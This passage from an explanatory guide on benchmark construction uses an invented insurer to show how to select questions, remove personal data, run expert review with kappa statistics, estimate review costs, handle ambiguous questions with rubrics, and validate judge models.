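On the questions the insurer keeps, the score rises from 0% on the first run to about 50% on the second, although nobody has changed the model. Every failure on the first run was bad luck, so only about half of them recur. If the insurer had fine-tuned the model between the two runs, it would have credited the training with the 50-point gain.

A real model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time, so the false gain is usually smaller. If it always gets 150 questions right, always gets 150 wrong, and gets the remaining 100 right half the time, it will fail about 200 on the first run. On a second run it will get about 25 of those 200 right, a false gain of 12.5 points.

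Settings that make the model repeat the same answer every time don't solve the problem. The original model would still score 0% on a second run, but fine-tuning changes its parameters, and a small change can turn an uncertain answer from wrong to right without teaching the model the fact.

The insurer could run the original model again on the selected questions and use the new score as its baseline, which would remove the false gain. But the selection would still have discarded every question the original model reliably got right. Those questions would show whether fine-tuning has destroyed knowledge, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

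If a company discards the questions its own model answers correctly, the remaining set is biased against its fine-tuned model in a comparison with a competitor's. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) compared model rankings before and after such filtering, and found that a fine-tuned model's rank never improved when it shared a base with the model used as the filter. TruthfulQA seems to have a similar bias. Lin and colleagues discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then wrote more questions without that filter. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that GPT-3 models do significantly better on the unfiltered questions.

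A filter based on one model also doesn't work for others. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an attempt to remove legal multiple-choice questions that a model could answer from the options alone. With the question text hidden, that model scored 20% on the remaining questions, below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 52%. The insurer has the same reason to be careful with the four-option versions of its questions, because a badly chosen wrong option can give away the answer.

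Selecting for difficulty also raises the share of flawed questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong reference answers. A model gets 70% of the 950 sound questions right and is marked wrong on all 50 flawed ones. If the insurer keeps only the questions marked wrong, 335 remain, and the flawed share rises from 5% to about 15%. In *BenchBench*, models that wrote more invalid questions also tended to produce tests that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones.

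The insurer should therefore fix its 400 questions before it looks at the original model's answers. If it wants a harder test, it can raise the quota for questions on exceptions or combined passages. The 40 questions from past errors should come from mistakes by employees or older systems, because using the original model's mistakes would again select questions based on its answers.

### Personal data and confidential details

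Questions from logs need more editing than the others because employees write about real customers. A message to the invented insurer's help desk might read, "Mrs Lindner in Kassel, policy 4471-902, burst pipe, 4,800 euros, husband in hospital so she needs it fast. Can I pay without asking Tom?" The insurer only needs to ask the model, "Can I pay a household water damage claim of 4,800 euros without asking my team leader?"

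The rewritten question keeps the type of claim, the amount and the employee's role, because the answer depends on them. If the rule had changed recently, the question would also need a date. To make the question harder to trace, the editor can change the amount to 4,650 euros, which is still below the limit. Changing it to 5,200 euros would reverse the answer, so somebody has to recheck the edited question against the rule.

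A program can find names, addresses and policy numbers, but it may miss details that identify someone indirectly. A question about a lightning strike on a village's only windmill identifies the owner without naming them. Under EU data protection law, information still counts as personal data if somebody could reasonably use it to identify the person. With only 120 log questions, a staff member can read them all and change the windmill to an ordinary building, unless the rule being tested is about windmills.

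The insurer should remove personal data before sending the questions to an outside drafting model, judge model or annotation firm. Since many people will have access to the set, it should also leave the original message out of each question's record, which can give the month and department instead. Cohen and colleagues published 200 real customer questions and describe in detail how they checked the answers, but they don't mention removing personal data.

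Confidential business details can be harder to remove, because the answer itself may be secret. If a question asks for the highest settlement the insurer would accept in a pending lawsuit, rewording won't help, and the question should stay out of the set. For less sensitive secrets, such as a discount that only senior underwriters are allowed to know about, the insurer can keep the question in a restricted part of the set and run it only on its own computers. It should also consider whether the discount belongs in the fine-tuning data, since any employee who uses the model could then ask the model about it.

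## Having experts check the answers, and what it costs

The invented insurer now has draft questions, each with a draft answer and a cited passage. Experts who know the business have to confirm the answers before it can use them to mark a model. The insurer sends the experts 800 drafts to end up with 600 questions. Some of the surplus drafts are second questions about the same fact, because the insurer has only 120 reserved facts and 80 late ones.

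### How the review works

Each draft goes to two experts who work in the subject and did not write the question, for instance senior claims handlers from two different offices. The owner of the subject, here the head of household claims, takes no part in this round but later settles any disagreement between the two.

Before seeing the draft answer, each expert gets the question and the name of the source of record, and writes down an answer and the passage that supports it. Suppose the draft gives the excess on a stolen bicycle as 75 euros. An expert who sees that figure will probably find it in the policy conditions and approve it. Without the draft, both experts answer 75 euros, but one adds that the customer pays nothing if the thief broke into a locked cellar, and cites an exception two pages later.

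*AGORA* (2026), a test on workplace documents, also had annotators answer questions without seeing the reference answers. They got 82.5% right on 40 questions they had not helped to write. They then worked through all 40 again with the reference reasoning and confirmed every reference answer, including the seven they had missed. An expert who contradicts a draft answer may have made a mistake, so the insurer should find the cause of the disagreement before changing the answer. The second round was a weaker check than the first, though, because people who follow someone else's reasoning tend to accept it.

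Next, a coordinator compares the two answers with the draft, and also compares the passages, because a correct answer can rest on the wrong grounds. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) found this problem in an audit of nine public tests that apply written rules to cases. In one tax case, the program behind the reference answer counted the taxpayer's dependent father twice and left out the taxpayer. The two mistakes cancelled out, and the exemption came to the correct $4,000. If record 217 cited a section on theft in which the limit was also 5,000 euros, its answer would be right today, but nobody would think to correct it when the limit for water damage changed.

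When the experts disagree, they first show each other their passages, which often settles the disagreement. Otherwise the owner decides. If both answers are defensible, the question needs a different kind of reference answer. The coordinator records both answers, the decision and the reason. For the bicycle question, the coordinator records that the draft was incomplete because it omitted the exception for locked cellars, and that the question now specifies a bicycle stolen from the street.

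Someone has to check these reasons too. In an audit reported in *RealCompanion* (2026), a test built from long-running conversations, the auditors disagreed with only 7 of 1,533 reference replies but found that nearly a fifth of the written reasons for them were wrong.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two experts agree on 85% of the drafts, they may seem reliable. But most drafts are correct, so two people who confirmed most of them without reading would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance the agreement is. Suppose the insurer's experts produce these results:

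| | Expert B confirms the draft | Expert B contradicts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A confirms the draft | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Expert A contradicts it | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 100 | 800 |

They agree on 680 of 800 drafts, or 85%. Each expert confirms 87.5% of the drafts. If they did so independently of each other, both would confirm 76.6% (0.875 × 0.875) and both would contradict 1.6% (0.125 × 0.125), so they would agree on 78.1% by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

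kappa = (0.850 − 0.781) ÷ (1 − 0.781) = 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa here was 0.31, and either expert alone would be a poor filter, since each confirmed 60 drafts that the other contradicted.

Kappa depends heavily on how many drafts are faulty. If each expert had confirmed only half the drafts, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. In a study by Li and colleagues, three experts reviewed 126 financial questions and passed every one by majority vote, with only four dissenting votes in total. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters, was −0.011, because nearly every rating was a pass and chance alone would have produced about the same agreement. Li and colleagues therefore also reported plain percentages, and the insurer should too.

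Neither measure can show whether the experts are right. If both claims handlers missed the increase in record 217's limit, both will answer 3,000 euros, and kappa will count this as agreement. Asking the experts for a passage with its validity dates catches many such cases, and experts from different offices are less likely to have missed the same circular.

The insurer can also test its experts. Li and colleagues note that if every draft passes review, you can't tell how well the reviewers detect faults, and that measuring this takes a sample with confirmed faults. To check for outdated beliefs, the insurer can mix in 20 questions about rules that changed in the past year, whose answers the owners have already confirmed. An expert who gives the old rule on six of them needs to look up every answer, even on familiar subjects.

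### The customs experts who checked TIDE

Sobhani and colleagues had two customs experts independently rate all 3,050 generated question-answer pairs in TIDE, their test on Bangladeshi customs rules:

| Rating | Meaning | Share on the first pass | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct, including the version in force and its date if the question needs them | 94.89% | Kept the pair |
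| 2 | The main fact is right, but a detail is missing or imprecise | 3.31% | Corrected the pair |
| 1 | A fact or date is wrong | 1.80% | Wrote a new pair on the same theme |

The two experts' kappa was 0.91. Because they rated so many pairs as correct, a kappa that high implies they gave the same rating about 99% of the time. They could see the answers they were rating, which makes it easier to agree with the answer and with each other, so the insurer should expect more disagreement from experts who answer blind. A replacement pair is also a new draft, so the expert who didn't write it should answer it blind.

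The share of correct pairs was 97.5% for multiple-choice questions but 92.3% for scenarios in which several amendments determined the answer. The insurer's 80 questions that combine passages will probably contain more faults than its 170 single-fact questions, so they deserve more of the experts' time.

### Wrong answers in published question sets

Some well-known tests have turned out to be much less reliable. Humanity's Last Exam is a public set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked it in *HLE-Verified*, using both expert review and language models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. They revised questions and explanations as well as answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or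 reference answer was wrong.

Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and other experts then chose one or combined them, changing as little as possible so the question still tested the same thing. For each unsettled question, Zhai and colleagues recorded what was uncertain and what kind of specialist could resolve it. Questions at the limits of expert knowledge are unusually hard to verify, so far fewer questions about the insurer's own rules should remain unsettled.

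The tax questions that Xiao and Cai audited are closer to company rules. Taxpayers must enter zero on the form if a certain subtraction gives a negative result, but the program that calculated the reference answers kept the negative number. In one case, applying the rule turns a refund of $387 into a tax bill of $703. This omission changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, and correcting it narrowed the measured gap between models. In another of the nine tests, running the program again reproduced the faulty values, so repeating a calculation can miss errors that reading the rule would reveal. Xiao and Cai chose which faults to examine closely, so their findings don't show how common such faults are.

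The insurer can find some faults cheaply, before it pays any experts, by searching for questions whose entire text is identical but whose answers contradict each other. In a third test, Xiao and Cai ran this search on 11,545 test records and found 60 groups of such questions.

Errors can also spread from one test to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes wrong answers that later tests copied, sometimes in many variants, because their builders assumed the original answers were correct. If the insurer reuses questions from an old staff quiz, its experts should answer them blind, like any others.

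### What a 5% error rate does to the scores

Suppose 5% of the insurer's 600 reference answers are wrong, roughly the share of pairs that the customs experts had to correct or replace. That makes 30 questions. A model that answered all 600 truthfully would score only 95%. For any other model, the score depends on what it answers to those 30:

measured score = true accuracy + (*m* − *t*) ÷ 600

Here *m* is how many of the 30 questions the model answers with the same wrong answer as the reference, and *t* is how many it answers truthfully. At worst, *m* or *t* is 30, and the score is 5 points too high or too low, respectively. When the insurer compares two versions of the model, one score can be too high and the other too low, so the difference could be off by up to 10 points.

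The error in the difference between the two versions' scores is usually much smaller, because the same faulty questions affect both. It can be larger if the documents used for fine-tuning contain the same errors. If the fine-tuned model repeats 24 of the 30 wrong answers and the original model only 2, the fine-tuned model gets 22 more undeserved marks, which adds 3.7 points to its measured gain. An error of that size would hardly cast doubt on a measured gain of 30 points, but it means a measured gain of 3 points could really be a loss.

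Errors also cluster. If 15 of the 30 wrong answers were among the 80 late questions, almost 19% of that group's answers would be wrong, and its score could be off by as many points. If the review cuts the wrong answers from 30 to 6, the overall score can be off by at most 1 point and a difference between two versions by at most 2. Even a thorough review can't guarantee that reduction, because it misses errors that both experts share. And if every answer were correct, the scores would still be uncertain because the set has only 600 questions.

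### What the review costs

The insurer can estimate the expert time in advance:

hours = (drafts × experts × minutes per answer + disputes × minutes per dispute) ÷ 60

This estimate assumes 12 minutes to check each answer, or 320 hours in total, and 20 minutes of expert time to settle each of 120 disputes, or another 40 hours. At $80 an hour, the 360 hours of review cost $28,800, or $48 for each of the 600 questions kept.

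These are planning assumptions, and a trial with 40 drafts would show how realistic they are. The 12-minute estimate depends on the drafter having already searched for contradictory documents. The 120 disputes are 15% of the drafts, slightly below the 17.5% of questions that annotators got wrong in *AGORA*'s blind test. Harder questions can take much longer. In an experiment in *OfficeQA Pro*, three people who had helped create the test answered 30 of its questions. With the right pages in front of them, they took 19.2 minutes per question and got 51.1% right. When they had to search the whole archive, they took 31.4 minutes and got 34.6% right. Many of those questions require statistical calculations, but few of the insurer's questions do.

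The total depends most on the time per answer. Each extra minute per answer adds about $2,100, while doubling the number of disputes adds $3,200. The formula leaves out drafting, coordination and the 40 questions about the company's known errors. Those questions take two hours each and would add $6,400.

Published costs are mostly far lower. For *LexPilot* (2026), two law graduates judged whether each of 800 legal enquiries gave enough information. *KoBLEX* (2025), a test on Korean law, paid each legal expert about $75 to revise 20 questions and evaluate 60 others. *MRMR* (2025) tests searches across text and images, and *ORCA* (2026) tests the translation of data science code. The costs per item below follow from the reported times and pay:

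| Project | Work on each item | Minutes in total | Pay per hour | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | Two experts judge an enquiry | 2.3 | $15 | $0.56 |
| *KoBLEX* | One expert revises or evaluates a question | 1.9 | About $30 | $0.94 |
| *MRMR* | One person annotates, another validates | 14 | $7 | $1.63 |
| *ORCA* | One person writes a short translation, another verifies it | 35 | $24 | $14 |
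| Invented insurer | Two experts answer blind and settle disputes | 27 | $80 | $36 |

The insurer's $36 is the cost per draft, before it discards a quarter of them. Most of the gap with *ORCA* comes from pay. At *ORCA*'s hourly rate, the insurer's 360 hours would cost $8,640, but outsiders don't know how the insurer's rules work in practice. The insurer's $80 an hour has to cover a senior employee's salary and overheads.

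The times also depend on how much the reviewers had to read. In two minutes, an expert can judge an enquiry or an answer with the source text alongside, but can't search a claims manual for exceptions. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three people checked each claim against up to ten web pages and recorded the URL and passage they relied on. This took about nine minutes per claim, or 294 hours in total. Reviewers of financial questions in *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) averaged between 2 and 11 minutes per question, depending on the reviewer and the documents.

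### A second review of a sample only

The insurer can save money by having the first expert answer all 800 drafts and the second answer only 200, chosen at random. If disputes arise at the same rate, this takes 210 hours and costs $16,800. When a draft has only one reviewer and that reviewer contradicts it, the insurer drops it.

The first expert's mistakes on the other 600 drafts go uncorrected. In the table of agreement above, expert A confirmed 60 drafts that expert B contradicted. Suppose the owner sided with B on 40 of them. A second review of 200 drafts would catch about 10 of those 40 faulty drafts and miss about 30, or 5% of the drafts that only one expert saw. The insurer could estimate from the sample how many faults remain, but not which drafts have them.

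*VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents, likewise had all its chart and table tasks reviewed once and only a sample reviewed a second time. The paper doesn't treat the reviewers' acceptance scores as a measure of the finished test's accuracy, partly because the scores and samples came from a larger collection.

### Sending experts only the drafts on which models disagree

Language models with access to the documents can answer every draft question first, as in *OfficeQA Pro*, so that experts see only the drafts where the models' answers contradict each other or the draft answer. Suppose this leaves 240 drafts for two experts to check, 60 of them are disputed, and one expert also reads a random 100 of the other 560. The review then takes 136 hours and costs $10,880.

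Many of the flagged drafts will be correct. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes such a filter for cybersecurity tests, which flags a question if at least half the models choose the same answer and that answer differs from the reference. An automated check of about 1,000 flagged questions judged the reference answer wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%, and most of the others remained uncertain. So a reviewer would need to read about four flagged questions to find one wrong answer. The check doesn't measure how many wrong answers the filter missed.

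Experts can still find questions and answers to improve after such a filter. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, used a trial run of models only to choose questions for experts to review again. The experts revised 78 reference answers and reworded 82 questions.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes how seven people spent about two years reviewing the labels in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents sorted into categories. They found that 11.8% of the test pages had a wrong or doubtful label. An automatic method estimated 2% to 6% and found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. It relied on a model trained on the same labels, which had learned errors as if they were correct where they were common and consistent. The insurer should therefore never use its fine-tuned model as a filter, because that model may have learned the same errors from the company's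 documents.

Corrections made this way also tend to favour the models that flagged the questions. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred model, describes an audit of questions that at least one of the strongest comparison models got wrong. Three other models then reviewed those questions. Such an audit can remove a wrong answer from the key if it made one of the comparison models lose a mark, but not if it gave all of them a mark they didn't deserve. The insurer can reduce the bias by choosing filter models that it doesn't intend to test.

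The 100 drafts chosen at random help estimate how many faulty answers the filter misses. In *RealCompanion*, reviewers found no faulty references in 119 items that an automated audit had passed, which suggests that at most about 2.5% of such items are faulty. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* items contains no faults, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. If all 100 of the insurer's drafts were correct, up to about 17 of the 560 answers could still be faulty.

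### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of human ratings with many from a judge model. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a few human ratings alone give an imprecise estimate, while the judge's many ratings give a biased one. The method uses the human ratings to measure the judge's average error and subtracts that error from the judge's result on the whole set.

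Suppose a judge model compares all 800 drafts with their source passages and passes 92%. Two experts review 100 drafts chosen at random. The judge passes 91 of these and the experts accept 86, so the judge's pass rate is 5 points too high. The estimated share of correct drafts is 92 − 5 = 87%.

The gain in precision may be modest. If the judge wrongly passed 7 of the 100 drafts and wrongly rejected 2, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with about 7 for the experts' ratings alone. Without the judge, the insurer would have needed about 125 expert ratings to match that precision. A less reliable judge adds less precision. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, and the researchers first filtered out comparisons on which it was likely to disagree with people. A refinement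 called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the automatic ratings get.

The 100 drafts the experts check have to be a random sample, or the correction may not apply to the other drafts. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume that earlier ratings don't influence which items people rate next. An insurer that sent its experts only the drafts on which the judge seemed unsure would break that assumption.

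Reviewing 100 drafts takes 45 hours and costs $3,600, but it doesn't correct the other 700. If 87% of the drafts are correct, about 90 of those 700 are still faulty, and nobody knows which. The insurer can best use this method early, to decide whether a batch is good enough to review in full or should be generated again.

| Approach | Expert hours | Cost | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
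| Two experts on all 800 drafts | 360 | $28,800 | Those that both experts share |
| Second expert on a random 200 | 210 | $16,800 | The first expert's mistakes on the other 600 |
| Experts on 240 flagged drafts and 100 others | 136 | $10,880 | Those that the models share with the draft |
| Prediction-powered inference with 100 drafts | 45 | $3,600 | Nearly all outside the 100; their number is estimated |

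For its final set, the insurer can best save money by skipping the second expert on some of the drafts where a wrong answer would do little harm. Suppose it has judged that a wrong answer would do serious harm in 500 of the 800 drafts. Two experts answer all of these and a random 100 of the other 300. With 90 disputes, this takes 310 hours and costs $24,800, which is $4,000 less than having two experts answer every draft. Only one expert sees the remaining 200 drafts, which cover low-risk matters like parking permits.

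## Questions with no single right answer

When two experts disagree about a draft, sometimes neither has made a mistake. The invented insurer's experts disputed 90 drafts, and in 36 of these the owner of the subject found both answers defensible. How the insurer should handle such a question depends on why it has more than one answer:

| Cause | Invented example | Questions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
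| The question omits a detail | "What is the highest sum insured for a bicycle?" It is 3,000 euros in Germany and 2,500 in Austria | 14 | Rewrite the question |
| Several wordings or procedures are correct | "How does a claims handler order a surveyor?" Either in the claims system or by phone | 10 | List the acceptable answers |
| The rule leaves room for judgement | "Do I have to refund a customer who was too ill to cancel in time?" | 6 | Score by rubric |
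| Experts differ on the facts | "Does a laminate floor that was under water for a day have to be replaced?" | 4 | Keep the spread of expert judgements |
| The company has no position | "Do we accept repair estimates written by AI?" The board has postponed the decision | 2 | Make "this is not settled" the reference answer |

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, propose a test that helps sort these questions. They call a question ambiguous if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the country and the US state have different capitals. "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once. By this test, the bicycle question needs rewriting and the surveyor question doesn't. The test doesn't help with the laminate floor question, because the experts understand it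 the same way and still contradict each other.

### Rewriting a question that omits a detail

Many questions have more than one plausible answer, though tests of question answering used to assume that each had only one. For *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. In the parts of the collection that they checked most thoroughly, over half of the questions had more than one. For example, "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" could mean the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the release in cinemas on 16 November.

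In a sample of 100 ambiguous questions, 39% had an unclear event (such as a film's release), 23% an unclear person or thing, and 13% an unclear time. Company questions have similar ambiguities. For example, "When did the new tariff start?" could refer to the day the board signed it or the day it took effect.

For each answer, the annotators made the smallest edit to the question that left only that answer correct. The insurer can do the same by adding "under a German household policy" to the question about bicycles. A small edit keeps the question close to what an employee would type.

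The person who drafts a question often can't see that it is ambiguous. Many of the ambiguities in Min and colleagues' collection appeared only after someone had read one or more Wikipedia pages. Two annotators working separately often found different answers, with an overlap (F1 score) of 60.8 out of 100. This is another reason to have two experts answer each draft blind.

Employees will still ask the short version. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each paired with a clarifying question. The insurer can keep its 14 original questions as an extra test outside the 600. The model passes the bicycle question if it asks which country the employee means or gives both sums with their countries, and fails if it answers only "3,000 euros".

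### Listing the acceptable answers

When a question has several correct answers, the reference answer is a list of them. Min and colleagues grouped different names for the same answer, so "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" counted as the same person. The insurer likewise needs to group different wordings of the same procedure and list different procedures separately.

Each record must also specify how many entries a model has to give. Either procedure is enough to answer a question about how to order a surveyor, but a list of the documents a customer has to send after a theft is incomplete if it leaves one out.

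The marking instructions need to match the type of question. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used a judge model that was told, for questions with a single answer, to mark "X or Y" as incorrect unless both are right. This stops a model from earning the mark by naming several candidates. The same instruction would be wrong for a question where any of several answers will do, so the judge had separate instructions for each of three question types. The judge agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of the sampled answers of each type. For the surveyor question, the insurer would accept "in the claims system or by phone" but reject "in the claims system or by fax", because it no longer takes faxed orders.

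### A rubric for a discretionary refund

A list of acceptable answers doesn't work for a rule that lets employees decide, because two employees can make opposite decisions and both follow the rule. The insurer can instead use a rubric that lists the points an answer must contain or avoid.

The best-known rubrics of this kind come from HealthBench (2025), a test of medical advice by Arora and colleagues. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. Helpful content earns points, while errors and safety risks lose them. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the formula for one conversation:

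score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones ÷ highest possible number of positive points

The insurer's invented refund rule reads: "Service agents may refund up to EUR 150 of premium to customers who missed the cancellation deadline for reasons beyond their control, such as a stay in hospital. Customers have no right to this refund. Higher amounts require a team leader's approval. The agent records the reason." The question is: "A customer was in hospital and missed the deadline to cancel her household policy. She wants 120 euros of premium back. Do I have to refund it?"

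| Statement | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may refund the money but doesn't have to | Required | +4 |
| A stay in hospital is a reason beyond the customer's control | Required | +3 |
| The agent can decide alone because the amount is within the 150-euro limit | Required | +2 |
| The agent must record the reason | Required | +1 |
| The customer has a right to the refund, or the insurer never gives such refunds | Forbidden | −6 |
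| The refund depends on a condition that the rule doesn't contain, such as a minimum stay in hospital | Forbidden | −3 |

Three answers from a model would score as follows:

| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete:** "You don't have to, but you may. A hospital stay is beyond her control, and 120 euros is within the 150-euro limit, so you don't need your team leader. I would refund it. Record the reason." | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 | 100% |
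| **Vague:** "That is at your discretion. Consider the circumstances of the case and consult the relevant guidelines." | 4 | 40% |
| **Falsely certain:** "Yes, she has a right to it, because a hospital stay is beyond her control. The amount is within the 150-euro limit, so you can pay it without your team leader. Record the reason." | 3 + 2 + 1 − 6 = 0 | 0% |

The complete answer recommends a refund. It could still have earned all 10 points if it had recommended refusing, perhaps because the customer had already received two such refunds. The rubric scores whether the model correctly describes the agent's freedom, not which decision it recommends.

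### Do rubrics reward vague answers?

Loose rubrics for open questions favour a model that commits itself to nothing. If the only required statement were that the agent may decide, the vague answer would get full marks. It gets only 40% because the rubric also requires the reason, the limit and the record.

The forbidden statements penalize false certainty. Without the 6-point deduction, the falsely certain answer would score 60%, higher than the vague one, even though an agent who believed it might tell the customer in writing that she was entitled to the money.

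The size of the deduction is a value judgment. If it were 1 point, the falsely certain answer would score 50%, still higher than the vague one. The owner of the subject should therefore set the points before anyone sees a model's answers.

If nobody specifies how to weigh the criteria, the judge model will probably decide for itself without disclosing how. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The judges received exact results for two answers on five criteria and were told to declare no winner if each answer was better on something. In 1,345 such conflicts, they still picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Judges with reasoning switched on almost never broke the rule in a similar test. But when the researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol the full answers and didn't specify how to weigh the criteria, it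 failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. The insurer can avoid the problem by having the judge mark each statement separately and using a program to add up the points.

Required statements also need exact wording. "Explains the limits appropriately" would leave the judge to decide what is appropriate, a problem that *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes for terms such as "legitimate viewpoint". In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, physicians also had trouble, often with plausible answers that left emergency thresholds or medication limits implicit. If the insurer's statement names the 150-euro limit, the marker only has to check whether the answer gives it.

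Judge models seem to be better at spotting forbidden content than at confirming required content. *MedRealMM* (2026) compared their marks with a physician panel's on 1,797 criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5 scored 0.920 on criteria for forbidden content and 0.768 on criteria for required content. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tested the grading of students' mathematics, experts insisted on the steps in the rubric, while the judge was often lenient if the solution looked plausible. In two of the examples, it identified the student's main error and still gave too many points. When the insurer checks its judge by hand, it should spend most of the time on required statements that the judge marked as met.

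The insurer also can't reuse a rubric from elsewhere without adapting it. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese health care and compared the result with a plain translation. In one case, a criterion about a cough syrup would have penalised a correct statement, because the Japanese product has different ingredients. Across 18 models, the judge's verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when it marked the same material again. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same, so a company that looked only at rankings would have missed these errors. A refund rubric from an insurer's Austrian subsidiary could cause similar errors in Germany.

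### Keeping the spread of expert judgements

Before the insurer concludes that experts differ on the facts, it should check whether they had enough information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. For part of the data, other physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty each conversation contained:

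| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| Missing or unclear information | 28.0% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| None | 13.2% |

Missing information was associated with twice as much disagreement, and genuine medical uncertainty with hardly any more than usual. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement must have other causes. The physicians were also marking answers against a criterion, so the figures don't show that they would agree on the medical question itself. Still, the insurer can start by checking whether its question left out a detail. If some of its surveyors were thinking of laminate with sealed joints and others of the ordinary kind, the insurer only needs to add the type of laminate to the question about the floor.

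Suppose the surveyors still disagree after that. The insurer asks ten of them, and seven say that the floor has to be replaced, while three say that it can usually be dried. A majority vote would make "replace it" the reference answer and treat three experienced surveyors as wrong. The insurer records the 7–3 split and each side's reasons instead. It can then sort the model's answers:

- "Most surveyors would replace it, but some would try drying it first" is right.
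- "It has to be replaced" agrees with the majority but is falsely certain.
- "It can be dried" agrees with the minority and is also falsely certain.
- "Laminate isn't damaged by water" agrees with nobody and is wrong.

Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the spread of answers for this reason, since a minority view can't be told apart from a mistake when only one answer is marked correct. They couldn't measure the spread well because 94.1% of the cases had only two physicians, and a 1–1 split looks the same whether the profession is evenly divided or nearly unanimous. Even with answers from ten surveyors, the share of all surveyors who would replace the floor could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. At 12 minutes each and $80 an hour, ten answers cost $160 per question, which the insurer can afford for its four questions but not for hundreds.

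The insurer should also record which expert gave each judgement, because people who appear to apply the same criteria may not be interchangeable. Pan and colleagues used a simple rule to predict which of two answers a person would prefer from that person's own scores for separate qualities. The prediction was wrong in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. It was wrong in 28.8% when they used the average scores of other raters instead, and about as often when they used the scores of a single other rater.

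### When the company has no position

On 9 June 2026, the insurer's board discussed repair estimates written by AI and postponed its decision. The minutes are among the 4,000 documents. The reference answer is "This is not settled. In June 2026 the board postponed the decision."

This differs from the 30 questions that no document answers, where the model should say that it can't tell. Here the insurer knows that it has no position, and the model could have learned this from the minutes. "I don't know" is therefore truthful but counts as an abstention. "Yes, we accept them" and "No, we don't" are both false.

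The owner has to confirm that the matter is open; an unresolved conflict between documents isn't enough. The company also can't call a fact unsettled because it is embarrassing. If the regulator reports that the insurer settled 81% of household claims within ten days, the board can't make that an open question by declining to comment. Once the board decides about AI estimates, "not settled" will no longer be correct, so the record needs a date for the next check.

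### Checking a judge model when two marks are defensible

Even with a good rubric, some answers are borderline. If a model writes "you would normally refund this", one expert may think it conveys that the agent has a choice, and another may not. Such disagreement makes it harder to choose a judge model, because the usual method is to compare each candidate's marks with those of experts who had to pick one mark per item.

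*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two marks are reasonable, people and models may have different habits in choosing between them, and comparing their marks then counts that difference as an error. Suppose the insurer tests two judges on 100 marking decisions. In 60 of them, only one mark is defensible. In the other 40, both "met" and "not met" are defensible, and experts who have to choose say "met" every time.

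| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear marks | 50 | 58 |
| Says "met" on the 40 borderline marks | 40 | 10 |
| Agreement if experts have to choose one mark | 90% | 68% |
| Agreement if experts may accept both marks | 90% | 98% |

The insurer would choose judge A by the usual method, although judge B makes far fewer real mistakes. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by letting raters select every reasonable mark. The difference will be small if few marks are borderline.

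The insurer can remedy this with little effort by adding "either" to the experts' options. In simulations for an earlier version of the paper *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, judges chosen using one rating per item with such an option were as good as those chosen using three ratings per item without it.

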